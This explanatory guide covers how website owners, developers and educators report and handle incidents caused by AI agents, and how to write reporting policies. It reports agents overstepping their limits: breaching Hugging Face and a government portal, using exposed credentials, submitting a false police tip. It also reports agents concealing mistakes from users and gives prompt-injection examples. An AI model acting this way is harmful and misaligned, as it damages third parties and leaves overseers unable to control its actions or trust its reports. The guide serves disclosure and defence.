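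The text an agent leaves may mention a task, a file name or a test. This can help the provider find the right records, but a model can get its own name wrong and a prankster can copy the style. Owners should be especially cautious when the only evidence is a large number of requests. *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) describes activity over three months, or about 175 requests a day. That many might go unnoticed on a busy public data service. The word "allegedly" is appropriate until the operator confirms the activity.

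The website owner's first message to a provider should state what the owner knows. "These addresses sent 340 forms to our site between 02:10 and 03:25 UTC on 4 October; please check whether the agent was yours" is better than "Your AI attacked us". The provider can search its own logs for the website's address, which the owner can't do.

### Who was running the agent

The operator is whoever gave the agent its task and access, so when a provider runs an agent in training or testing, the provider is the operator. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July. No customer was involved, and OpenAI chose the task, the level of safeguards and the network, so it cannot pass the complaint to a developer.

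Anthropic was also the operator in the Philadelphia case. Claude was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. An instruction not to submit forms could have prevented the false tip.

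A provider may blame a contractor for what its agent did. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced intrusions by their models to misconfigured test environments, and that the testing firm Irregular was involved in all three companies' cases. Meta blamed a mistake by the firm. An affected owner doesn't need to decide whether the provider or the contractor was at fault. The provider supplied the model and agreed to the test, so it should respond to the owner and take up the matter with its contractor.

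If the agent belongs to a provider's customer, the report should go to the customer instead of the provider. Suppose a company that sells data on chemical prices builds an agent on an OpenAI model, and the agent submits hundreds of order forms to a university's chemical store. The company chose the task and the tools, and it can stop the agent at once. OpenAI did not send the agent there, though it can suspend the company's account and work on the model.

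OpenAI monitors some customers' agents. *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its developer documentation, describes automatic checks on whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The checks can stop a conversation, but OpenAI warns that they can miss problems and tells developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. The chemical-price company therefore can't excuse itself on the grounds that OpenAI's monitoring flagged nothing. A flag wouldn't prove the company was at fault either, since OpenAI says it only means that someone should review the agent's actions.

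| Operator | Write first to | Ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, in training or testing | Provider | A list of everything the agent did, and deletion of anything it took |
| Testing firm working for the provider | Provider | The same, and confirmation that the firm has stopped the test |
| Business using the provider's model | The business | An immediate stop, and the same list |
| Private user of a chat product | Provider | Action on the account, and preservation of the records |
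| Unknown | The company that owns the network address, and any provider the evidence points to | Preservation of the records, and forwarding of the complaint to the customer |

A provider often refuses to name a customer for privacy reasons. It can still forward the complaint and keep the records in case the police or a court ask for them.

### When to treat it as an ordinary intrusion

The owner should treat the event as an intrusion if the agent reached something private, used someone's password or key, changed the system without permission or made the service unavailable. That means closing the way in, replacing passwords and keys, and checking what the agent read or altered. These steps are needed even if nobody ordered the agent to break in, because someone else could find and use a stolen password.

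OpenAI's categories are a rough guide to how an owner should respond. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists bypassing access controls, using exposed credentials, injecting queries or commands, and reaching the internal workings of running software. An owner should treat any of these as an intrusion. The remaining category, "agent spam", covers posts that may alter a site's information and need cleaning up. An owner can usually deal with spam alone by blocking the sender and restoring the pages, but should also check whether the same visitor tried anything else. Philadelphia's police made such a check after the false tip and found no evidence of unauthorised access.

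Reading public pages is not normally an intrusion, even when an agent does it in an odd way. According to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian account of BBC reporting, OpenAI said the data its agents took from United States government sites was public. OpenAI added that some organisations might decide there was nothing to worry about, while others might find a weakness they wanted to fix.

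The owner may also have legal duties as a victim. Under European Union and British data protection law, an organisation normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the owner first learns of the breach from the provider's notice, it could have three days to assess an incident from three months earlier, so it shouldn't wait for the provider's full explanation before starting that assessment.

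### Whom to tell

None of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google channels described earlier is specifically for owners of systems that an agent has acted on. Their bounties for hijacked agents are designed for researchers who have tested the provider's product. Providers were changing their procedures in the autumn of 2026, so owners should first check the provider's website and security.txt file for a newer contact. If there is none, the best choice is the security address for an intrusion and the support team for spam, with a copy to the legal department in serious cases.

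The message should say that it is an incident notice, not a bounty submission. An owner describing events on their own website does not need to accept a bounty's confidentiality rules and should avoid any form that requires them. If the only security contact is such a form, the owner can send the notice by letter to the provider's legal department instead.

In the message, the owner should include the evidence and ask the provider whether the agent has stopped, what it copied, where the copies went and whether it left anything behind that the owner hasn't found. The owner should also ask the provider to preserve its records and reply by a stated date.

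The website's owner should tell the hosting company on the same day, since it may have logs the owner doesn't. An intrusion may also justify a report to the police or the national cybersecurity team. If the same messages appear on several unrelated sites, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact the provider on behalf of all of them. An owner who finds only a few odd comments on a personal page probably only needs to write to the provider and the host.

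### OpenAI's framework for misalignment

OpenAI knew about its agents' activity on the German wiki and chose not to disclose it. It later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. Those may be fair reasons not to publish another research report, but they don't justify leaving the wiki's owner uninformed.

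OpenAI promised criteria for such cases, and on 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of misbehaviour. OpenAI's definition of misalignment covers any conflict with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. The framework can therefore include agent spam, which may not breach any security boundary, and a model hiding its mistakes from a user.

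Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible case. The safety and alignment teams then examine what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. The same teams decide whether to publish. They place each case on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
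| Larger investigation | None |

The third track covers complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations. OpenAI said it would have included the Hugging Face attack, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework sets deadlines for the simpler cases but not for those most likely to matter to an outsider. OpenAI could set a short deadline for a first private warning and leave the date of the public report open, since it may need time before it publishes.

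Accounts differ on whether outsiders can submit a case. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the framework as a way for users to report misalignment. Gulf News, The Korea Times and NDTV all describe a process that starts with employees, and they are probably right. An outsider can still ask whoever receives the complaint to flag it under the framework of 16 September. This request takes one sentence and may get the complaint to the right team.

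The framework also leaves OpenAI to judge its own cases. OpenAI says the first six reports do not cover all known cases and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs. NDTV notes that the company has acknowledged some incidents only after others published them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI plans to write more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the United States government.

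### How long affected organisations waited

A provider can warn an affected organisation long before publishing anything. OpenAI said on 25 September that it was notifying organisations on a rolling basis, starting with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, impaired a service or otherwise harmed a website. It generally withholds the organisations' names but leaves them free to speak publicly, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

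Two cases have dates for both the event and the notice.

| Affected organisation | Event | Notice | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs a portal for Medicare statistics | OpenAI agent entered the portal on 18 June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 84 days |
| Philadelphia police | Claude submitted the false tip on 18 July 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 81 days |

The Australian case was more serious because, according to Tom's Hardware, the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones. For twelve weeks, OpenAI did not warn the agency to check the files.

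In Philadelphia, the larger failure was in detection. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, according to the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Providers can miss incidents even when they search for them. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three intrusions during the summer. It missed a fourth, from January, because the search had left out some transcripts. Anthropic found that intrusion only in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

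OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Four were Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The total does not show how long each organisation waited or how many have yet to be notified. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI still had roughly 50 petabytes of data to search and expected the review to take months. A website owner who has heard nothing therefore can't assume that no agent visited.

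The broadest figures come from Manifold Security, which sells AI security products and so benefits when companies worry about agents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes Manifold's list of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 12% of the incidents (about seven) were reported with the exact model and version, and 24% (about fourteen) with a full account of the cause.

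The ledger measures the time to public disclosure, so some affected organisations may have received a private warning sooner. It also leaves out incidents that are still undisclosed, which could have much longer delays. The missing details are a clearer problem, because without the model and version, a developer who reads about an incident can't tell whether their own application uses the same model. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested CVE records as an imperfect pattern for what a disclosure should contain.

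Providers have no common deadline for notifying website owners. The incident-reporting laws described in the previous section mainly require notice to governments, and the agreement that major AI companies signed at the White House in September is not binding.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It claims this amounts to a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. No court has tested these allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

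The state says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The figure counts incidents, and one incident can affect several organisations, so it doesn't conflict with the 100 organisations OpenAI notified. The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

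OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. It also pointed to its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, an independent report and notices it sent to affected organisations. Soon after the suit, it named four outside evaluators that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will assess OpenAI's monitoring. Better monitoring could shorten the longest part of a delay like the one in Philadelphia, although that case involved Anthropic.

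California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A website owner who wants to recover clean-up costs would probably have to ask OpenAI directly or bring a separate claim, and should keep a record of the hours and money spent.

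## How to write a reporting policy for an application or a course

A developer or educator can save people who find faults a lot of searching by publishing a short reporting policy. On GitHub, the policy usually goes in a file named SECURITY.md, which the site links from the project's Security tab. A security.txt file gives the contact for a website. SECURITY.md is stored with the code, so anyone who copies the whole chemistry course also gets the contact.

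The policy should give a private contact and state which versions the maintainers still patch, which faults they will fix, which they will forward, which models the project uses and when the person reporting a fault can expect a reply. The contact must be private because anyone who reads a public report of an exposed key can find the key. GitHub offers a private form for this, and the *Security Policy* of Open WebUI, a chat interface that people run on their own servers, allows reports only through that form. A first-year student may not have a GitHub account, so a course should also give an email address.

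Software projects usually support a few recent versions. For example, Microsoft's *Security Policy* for one of its Azure sample projects promises security fixes for the current release and the two minor versions before it. A course rarely has numbered releases, so its policy could name the terms whose material the educator still corrects.

A policy can promise slow replies as long as the estimate is honest. LangChain, which maintains open-source frameworks for building applications on language models, aims to validate the most serious reports within 2 working days of Intigriti verifying them, and minor ones within 15. Open WebUI tells finders to expect several weeks, "with stretches of silence along the way". A volunteer can't match LangChain's times but can easily warn finders about delays, as Open WebUI does.

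### The clause that excludes the model

Policies for applications built on hosted models often include a sentence such as "The behaviour of third-party AI models is out of scope." This is reasonable for a fault that only the provider can repair. If the model's answers describe the solvent as safe to heat even outside the application, changing the course's code will not retrain the model.

The trouble is that the model plays some part in nearly every fault in such an application, so a busy maintainer can use the clause to close almost any report. It should not turn away these four:

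- The assistant emails a student's marks to a stranger. The model obeyed hidden text, but the developer let the email tool write to any address.
- The website displays the model's reply without filtering it, and the reply contains a script that runs in the reader's browser.
- The chatbot reveals an access key. The report may look like one about a model's odd answer, but somebody put the key where the model could read it.
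- A learner copies a notebook's example code, which runs whatever the model writes as a command.

Maintainers should accept a report if a change to their project would prevent the harm even if the model kept behaving the same way. The policy for reeln, a small plugin that calls OpenAI's API, is about right. Its maintainers accept reports that the plugin handles OpenAI's replies unsafely or that the files it generates let someone inject a command, and they refer reports of flaws in the API itself to OpenAI.

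### What three projects accept

LangChain excludes prompt injection and unsafe model behaviour unless they are used to exploit a real vulnerability in a framework's code. In 2024, for example, someone reported on the bounty site huntr that prompt injection in a LangChain component led to a database injection, a flaw that code can prevent. LangChain also accepts reports of leaked keys if the leak has a meaningful impact.

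However, LangChain's programme excludes templates, examples and demos. That may be fair for a framework, since LangChain does not run the applications people build from its examples, but a course that copied this exclusion would refuse reports about most of what it publishes. LangChain's *Security policy* tells developers to assume that a model will use any permission it has, including permission to delete data. If an official example gave a model more access than it needed, the people who copied it would be at risk. The programme would not accept a report about that example, though the finder could try the address LangChain gives for other security concerns.

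Flaws in code copied from the OpenAI Cookbook, a collection of worked examples, can belong with three different groups. The Cookbook's maintainers handle flaws in the example itself, and OpenAI handles flaws in its service. The Python examples also generally use OpenAI's Python library, which another company, Stainless, generates. OpenAI's *Security Policy* in version 2.10.0 of the library sends flaws in the library to Stainless. Even reeln's careful policy sends them to OpenAI instead.

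Microsoft's *generative-ai-for-beginners* is a course of 21 lessons with its own security file. The file in a sister course, *ML-For-Beginners*, covers every repository Microsoft owns. In it, Microsoft asks people to report vulnerabilities to its security centre rather than in public issues. This gives learners a staffed contact, but only for faults that meet Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability. A lesson that exposes a key would probably qualify, but one that explains titration badly would not.

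Microsoft's policy for the Azure sample project is more useful as a pattern because it lists the parts it covers, including the sample code and any instructions for GitHub's Copilot assistant that make prompt injection possible. It excludes flaws in Azure services and in code that Microsoft's partners have written in customers' copies of the project. An educator could add a category from the GenAI Security Project, which accepts reports of errors in its published guidance that weaken security. In a course, an instruction to paste a key into a notebook is such an error, even if the code runs.

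### Forwarding a report or pointing to the provider

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao and colleagues recommend that companies selling AI applications either run a disclosure programme and forward relevant reports to the model's provider, or name the AI services they use and direct finders to the right policies.

Forwarding suits a company because it has the logs and the system prompt, so it can repeat the test without the application. If 40 students report the same false answer, the company can also combine their complaints into one report with a failure rate instead of sending the provider 40 screenshots. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* fits this arrangement, since it asks developers to have a person monitor their users' reports and to tell OpenAI about safety or security issues.

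A volunteer will usually do better to name the model and point to the provider's policy. This takes a paragraph and spares the volunteer a correspondence that may last months. The finder will still need the model version and request identifier, so the volunteer should offer to supply them. The policy also has to name the right channel. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy*, for instance, sends false answers to a separate channel, so a link to OpenAI's security page alone would misdirect someone reporting the solvent answer.

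The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Langdock, which sells an AI platform, excludes systems owned by others and asks finders to report to the vendor directly. Finders can easily do this if they know who the vendor is, but they may not know when the chatbot has a college's name at the top.

Maintainers should ask the finder before forwarding a report. Some bounties reward only the first report, so forwarding a flaw could cost the finder the reward. Anthropic's bounty also requires the submitter to be the rightful author, which makes it awkward to pass on someone else's text. The simplest solution is for the finder to file the report and send the maintainers its reference number. If the finder would rather not, the maintainers can submit their own test results and credit the finder, if the finder agrees.

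Strict confidentiality rules can prevent forwarding. Open WebUI forbids reporters to disclose a vulnerability to "any other organization" until the project has published an advisory. The rule is meant to give the maintainers time to fix the flaw and alert users, which is fair, but as written it could also stop someone from warning a model's provider or another project with the same flaw. A policy can keep details from the public and still allow private reports to anyone who has to fix the flaw.

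Forwarding also produces duplicates, because many applications use the same model. When a developer finds that a model obeys hidden text, many others may have already told the provider. A new route for stealing data or a much higher failure rate is still worth forwarding, but another wording of a known attack probably isn't.

### Whether European law requires forwarding

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require some manufacturers to report flaws to the makers of their components. Article 13(6), which Cyberday's *Article 13.6* reproduces, applies when a manufacturer identifies a vulnerability in a component "integrated in the product with digital elements". Whether this requirement covers a hosted model depends first on the application.

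According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the European Commission's final guidance, an app installed on a phone is such a product, but a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports a product's functions. The duty could therefore cover a tutoring company's phone app but would not cover its website by itself.

The next question is whether the model is part of that app. Remote processing is part of a product if it happens at a distance, the product needs it to perform one of its functions, and the manufacturer designed and developed the software or took responsibility for its development. A tutoring app that calls Claude meets the first two conditions but normally not the third, because Anthropic built Claude for general use. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that an earlier draft of the guidance reserved the third condition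 for software made to the manufacturer's own specifications. The hosted model may well count as part of a provider's own phone app, because the provider developed both.

SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* explains that a manufacturer must assess an outside company's general cloud storage like any other component it depends on. The same reasoning suggests that the tutoring company has to assess the risks of using Claude, even though it doesn't control the model. But this doesn't establish that Claude is an "integrated" component under Article 13(6). That article also requires manufacturers who have written a fix to share the code where appropriate, which suggests it was written for software a customer can modify. Article 13(6) clearly covers a client library inside the app and probably covers a downloaded model that ships with it, but whether it covers a model behind an API remains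 open.

Even if a hosted model did count as a component, few of the chemistry course's faults would trigger the duty. Sorena's *Vulnerability handling and disclosure* says the draft guidance limited the duty to flaws in the component itself, not in how the manufacturer combined it with other code. The unrestricted email tool is the developer's own flaw, and the false advice about the solvent is hardly a security vulnerability. A leak of another customer's text from the provider's service would be the fault most likely to trigger the duty.

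Article 13(6) applies from 11 December 2027. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding. Under a separate duty that began on 11 September 2026, manufacturers must notify authorities of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. A manufacturer has to notify the authorities of a flaw in someone else's component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product.

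Under the guidance, manufacturers should report flaws through the component maker's published channel. They needn't report a flaw if they can confirm that the maker already knows about it or if nobody maintains the component any longer.

A volunteer who gives away a study tool outside any commercial activity does not have a manufacturer's duties, but a company that builds the tool into a product does. Those duties include vetting components, and Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER II* confirms that this covers non-commercial open-source software. The company will have to report flaws in the tool to the volunteer, so the volunteer needs a contact address even though the law doesn't require them to publish one. The Act gives lighter duties to stewards, which are organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA,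 the EU's cybersecurity agency, says stewards must report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that they take part in a project's development.

### A policy for the chemistry chatbot

The following policy assumes that the college runs the chatbot and calls Claude through Anthropic's own API. The email address is invented.

> **Reporting a fault in the first-year chemistry chatbot**
>
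> **Contact.** Please send security problems and dangerous answers to chembot@college.example, which two members of staff read. Please don't post them in a public issue, though typing errors and broken links can go there.
>
> **Versions.** We maintain this term's website and notebook. We also correct older notebooks if they expose a key or run unsafe commands.
>
> **What we fix.** We fix our code, examples, instructions to the model, handouts and keys, and we control what the assistant can read, send or change. We accept reports about all of these, even when the model's behaviour triggered the fault.
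>
> **What we forward.** We can't retrain the model. If it gives a harmful or false answer even without our application, we will reduce the risk here and offer to report it to the provider. We won't pass on your name or conversation without your agreement. If you prefer to report it yourself, we will give you the technical details.
>
> **Model.** The chatbot uses Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic takes reports of unsafe answers at usersafety@anthropic.com and flaws in its own service through its Responsible Disclosure Policy.
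>
> **Replies.** We reply within three working days in term time and within ten at other times. We will tell you whether we will fix the fault, forward it or do neither, and why.
>
> **Testing and publishing.** Please test with your own account and invented data, and stop if you see anyone else's data. Please give us 30 days before you publish. You may tell the provider, a coordinator or a regulator at any time.

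The policy leaves out a safe harbour because an educator usually can't promise one on the college's behalf. If the college agrees to one, it should go under "Testing and publishing".

Suppose a former student writes that she copied code from last year's notebook into a chess club's website. A visitor asked the site's chatbot to produce a command, the copied code ran it, and the visitor got a list of the server's files. A maintainer whose policy has the usual clause might close the report as prompt injection. The college's staff accept it because their policy makes them responsible for their examples, including unsafe code in older notebooks. They reproduce the fault with a harmless command, replace the code with a short list of permitted calculations, and post a notice for other learners who copied the old version. The former student has to repair the club's website herself. The staff have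 nothing to forward, because the model wrote what the visitor asked for.

The second report comes from a current student, who sends a screenshot, with her name at the top, of the advice about the solvent. Staff test her question with and without the course handout and find that the handout causes most of the dangerous answers. They correct the handout the same day and stop the chatbot from answering questions about heating solvents.

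The model also gives a few dangerous answers without the handout. Those should be reported to the provider, but the student doesn't reply when staff ask to forward her report. Staff instead send their own test results, which contain nothing of hers, to usersafety@anthropic.com and record the date, the channel and what they sent. They then tell the student what they have fixed and that Anthropic doesn't promise to reply to emails sent to that address.

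### Signs that a policy is failing

An out-of-date contact is easy to miss because people rarely complain about a message they think has arrived. OpenAI left a copy of its contact file on a secondary server with an expiry date of 17 January 2024. In the 2024 GitHub discussion *Please add a security policy on how to report security issues*, a maintainer of OpenAI's Python library gave an address for Stainless at a different domain from the one in the later security file. Old addresses may still work, and maintainers can check by sending themselves a test report every term. Microsoft avoids some of this trouble by using a shorter security file that links to one central page, so it can change the contact once for many projects.

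Contradictory instructions are just as bad. One small project's *Security Policy* asks people to report vulnerabilities by opening an issue, then tells them not to open a public issue. LangChain's open-source programme on Intigriti pays no bounties, but the company's documentation calls it a "bug bounty" and its *Responsible Disclosure* page lists a reward scale for open-source flaws. A finder could work for weeks expecting a payment that the programme doesn't offer.

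Public issues that contain keys or students' names show that people can't find the private reporting route, or don't trust it. If an issue contains a key, the maintainer should cancel the key before hiding the issue, because GitHub may already have emailed the issue's text to everyone following the project.

A maintainer who closes a report because the fault lies elsewhere should use the last message to name the organisation and channel that can take the report. In huntr's public list, some old reports about LangChain show only labels such as "informative" or "not applicable". These labels may be correct, but a finder can't learn from them where else to report the fault.

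The last check is to choose three reports that the project claims to have forwarded and look for the date, the recipient and any reference number for each. If nobody can find these details, the project can't show that it sent the reports, and the next maintainer won't know which faults the provider has heard about.

### A procedure for the classroom

A teacher who sees a harmful reply during a lesson has no time to read a policy, so schools can fill in the names and contacts below and keep the page beside the computers.

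1. **Stop use.** Ask the class to stop using the chatbot, but leave the conversation open. If the tool can send messages or change files, disconnect it or ask the technician to do so.
2. **Protect the student.** Deal with any immediate danger first, such as a flask already on the heat. If the reply concerns self-harm, sex or abuse, stay with the student and call the safeguarding lead. Don't ask the student to repeat the conversation.
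3. **Save the exchange.** Record the time, the tool and the messages that led to the reply. Replace the student's name with "Student A", and leave out marks, photographs and unrelated chats. Never copy sexual imagery of a child. Keep the device as it is and follow the safeguarding lead's instructions.
4. **Tell the responsible person the same day.** This is the safeguarding lead for harm to a student, the data protection officer for exposed personal data, and the head of science for dangerous laboratory advice. That person decides whether to inform parents and whether other classes should stop too.
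5. **Report to the supplier.** Send the saved exchange to the company that supplies the tool and ask whether it will repair the fault or forward it to the model's provider. Write down the date and any reference number. If the college built the chatbot, report to its developer.
6. **Decide whether to resume.** The responsible person should make this decision, not the teacher alone. The class can resume once the supplier has removed the cause and someone has checked the repair, or once the school has ruled out the risky use, such as questions about laboratory safety. If the supplier hasn't replied after a week, the school should consider using another tool.
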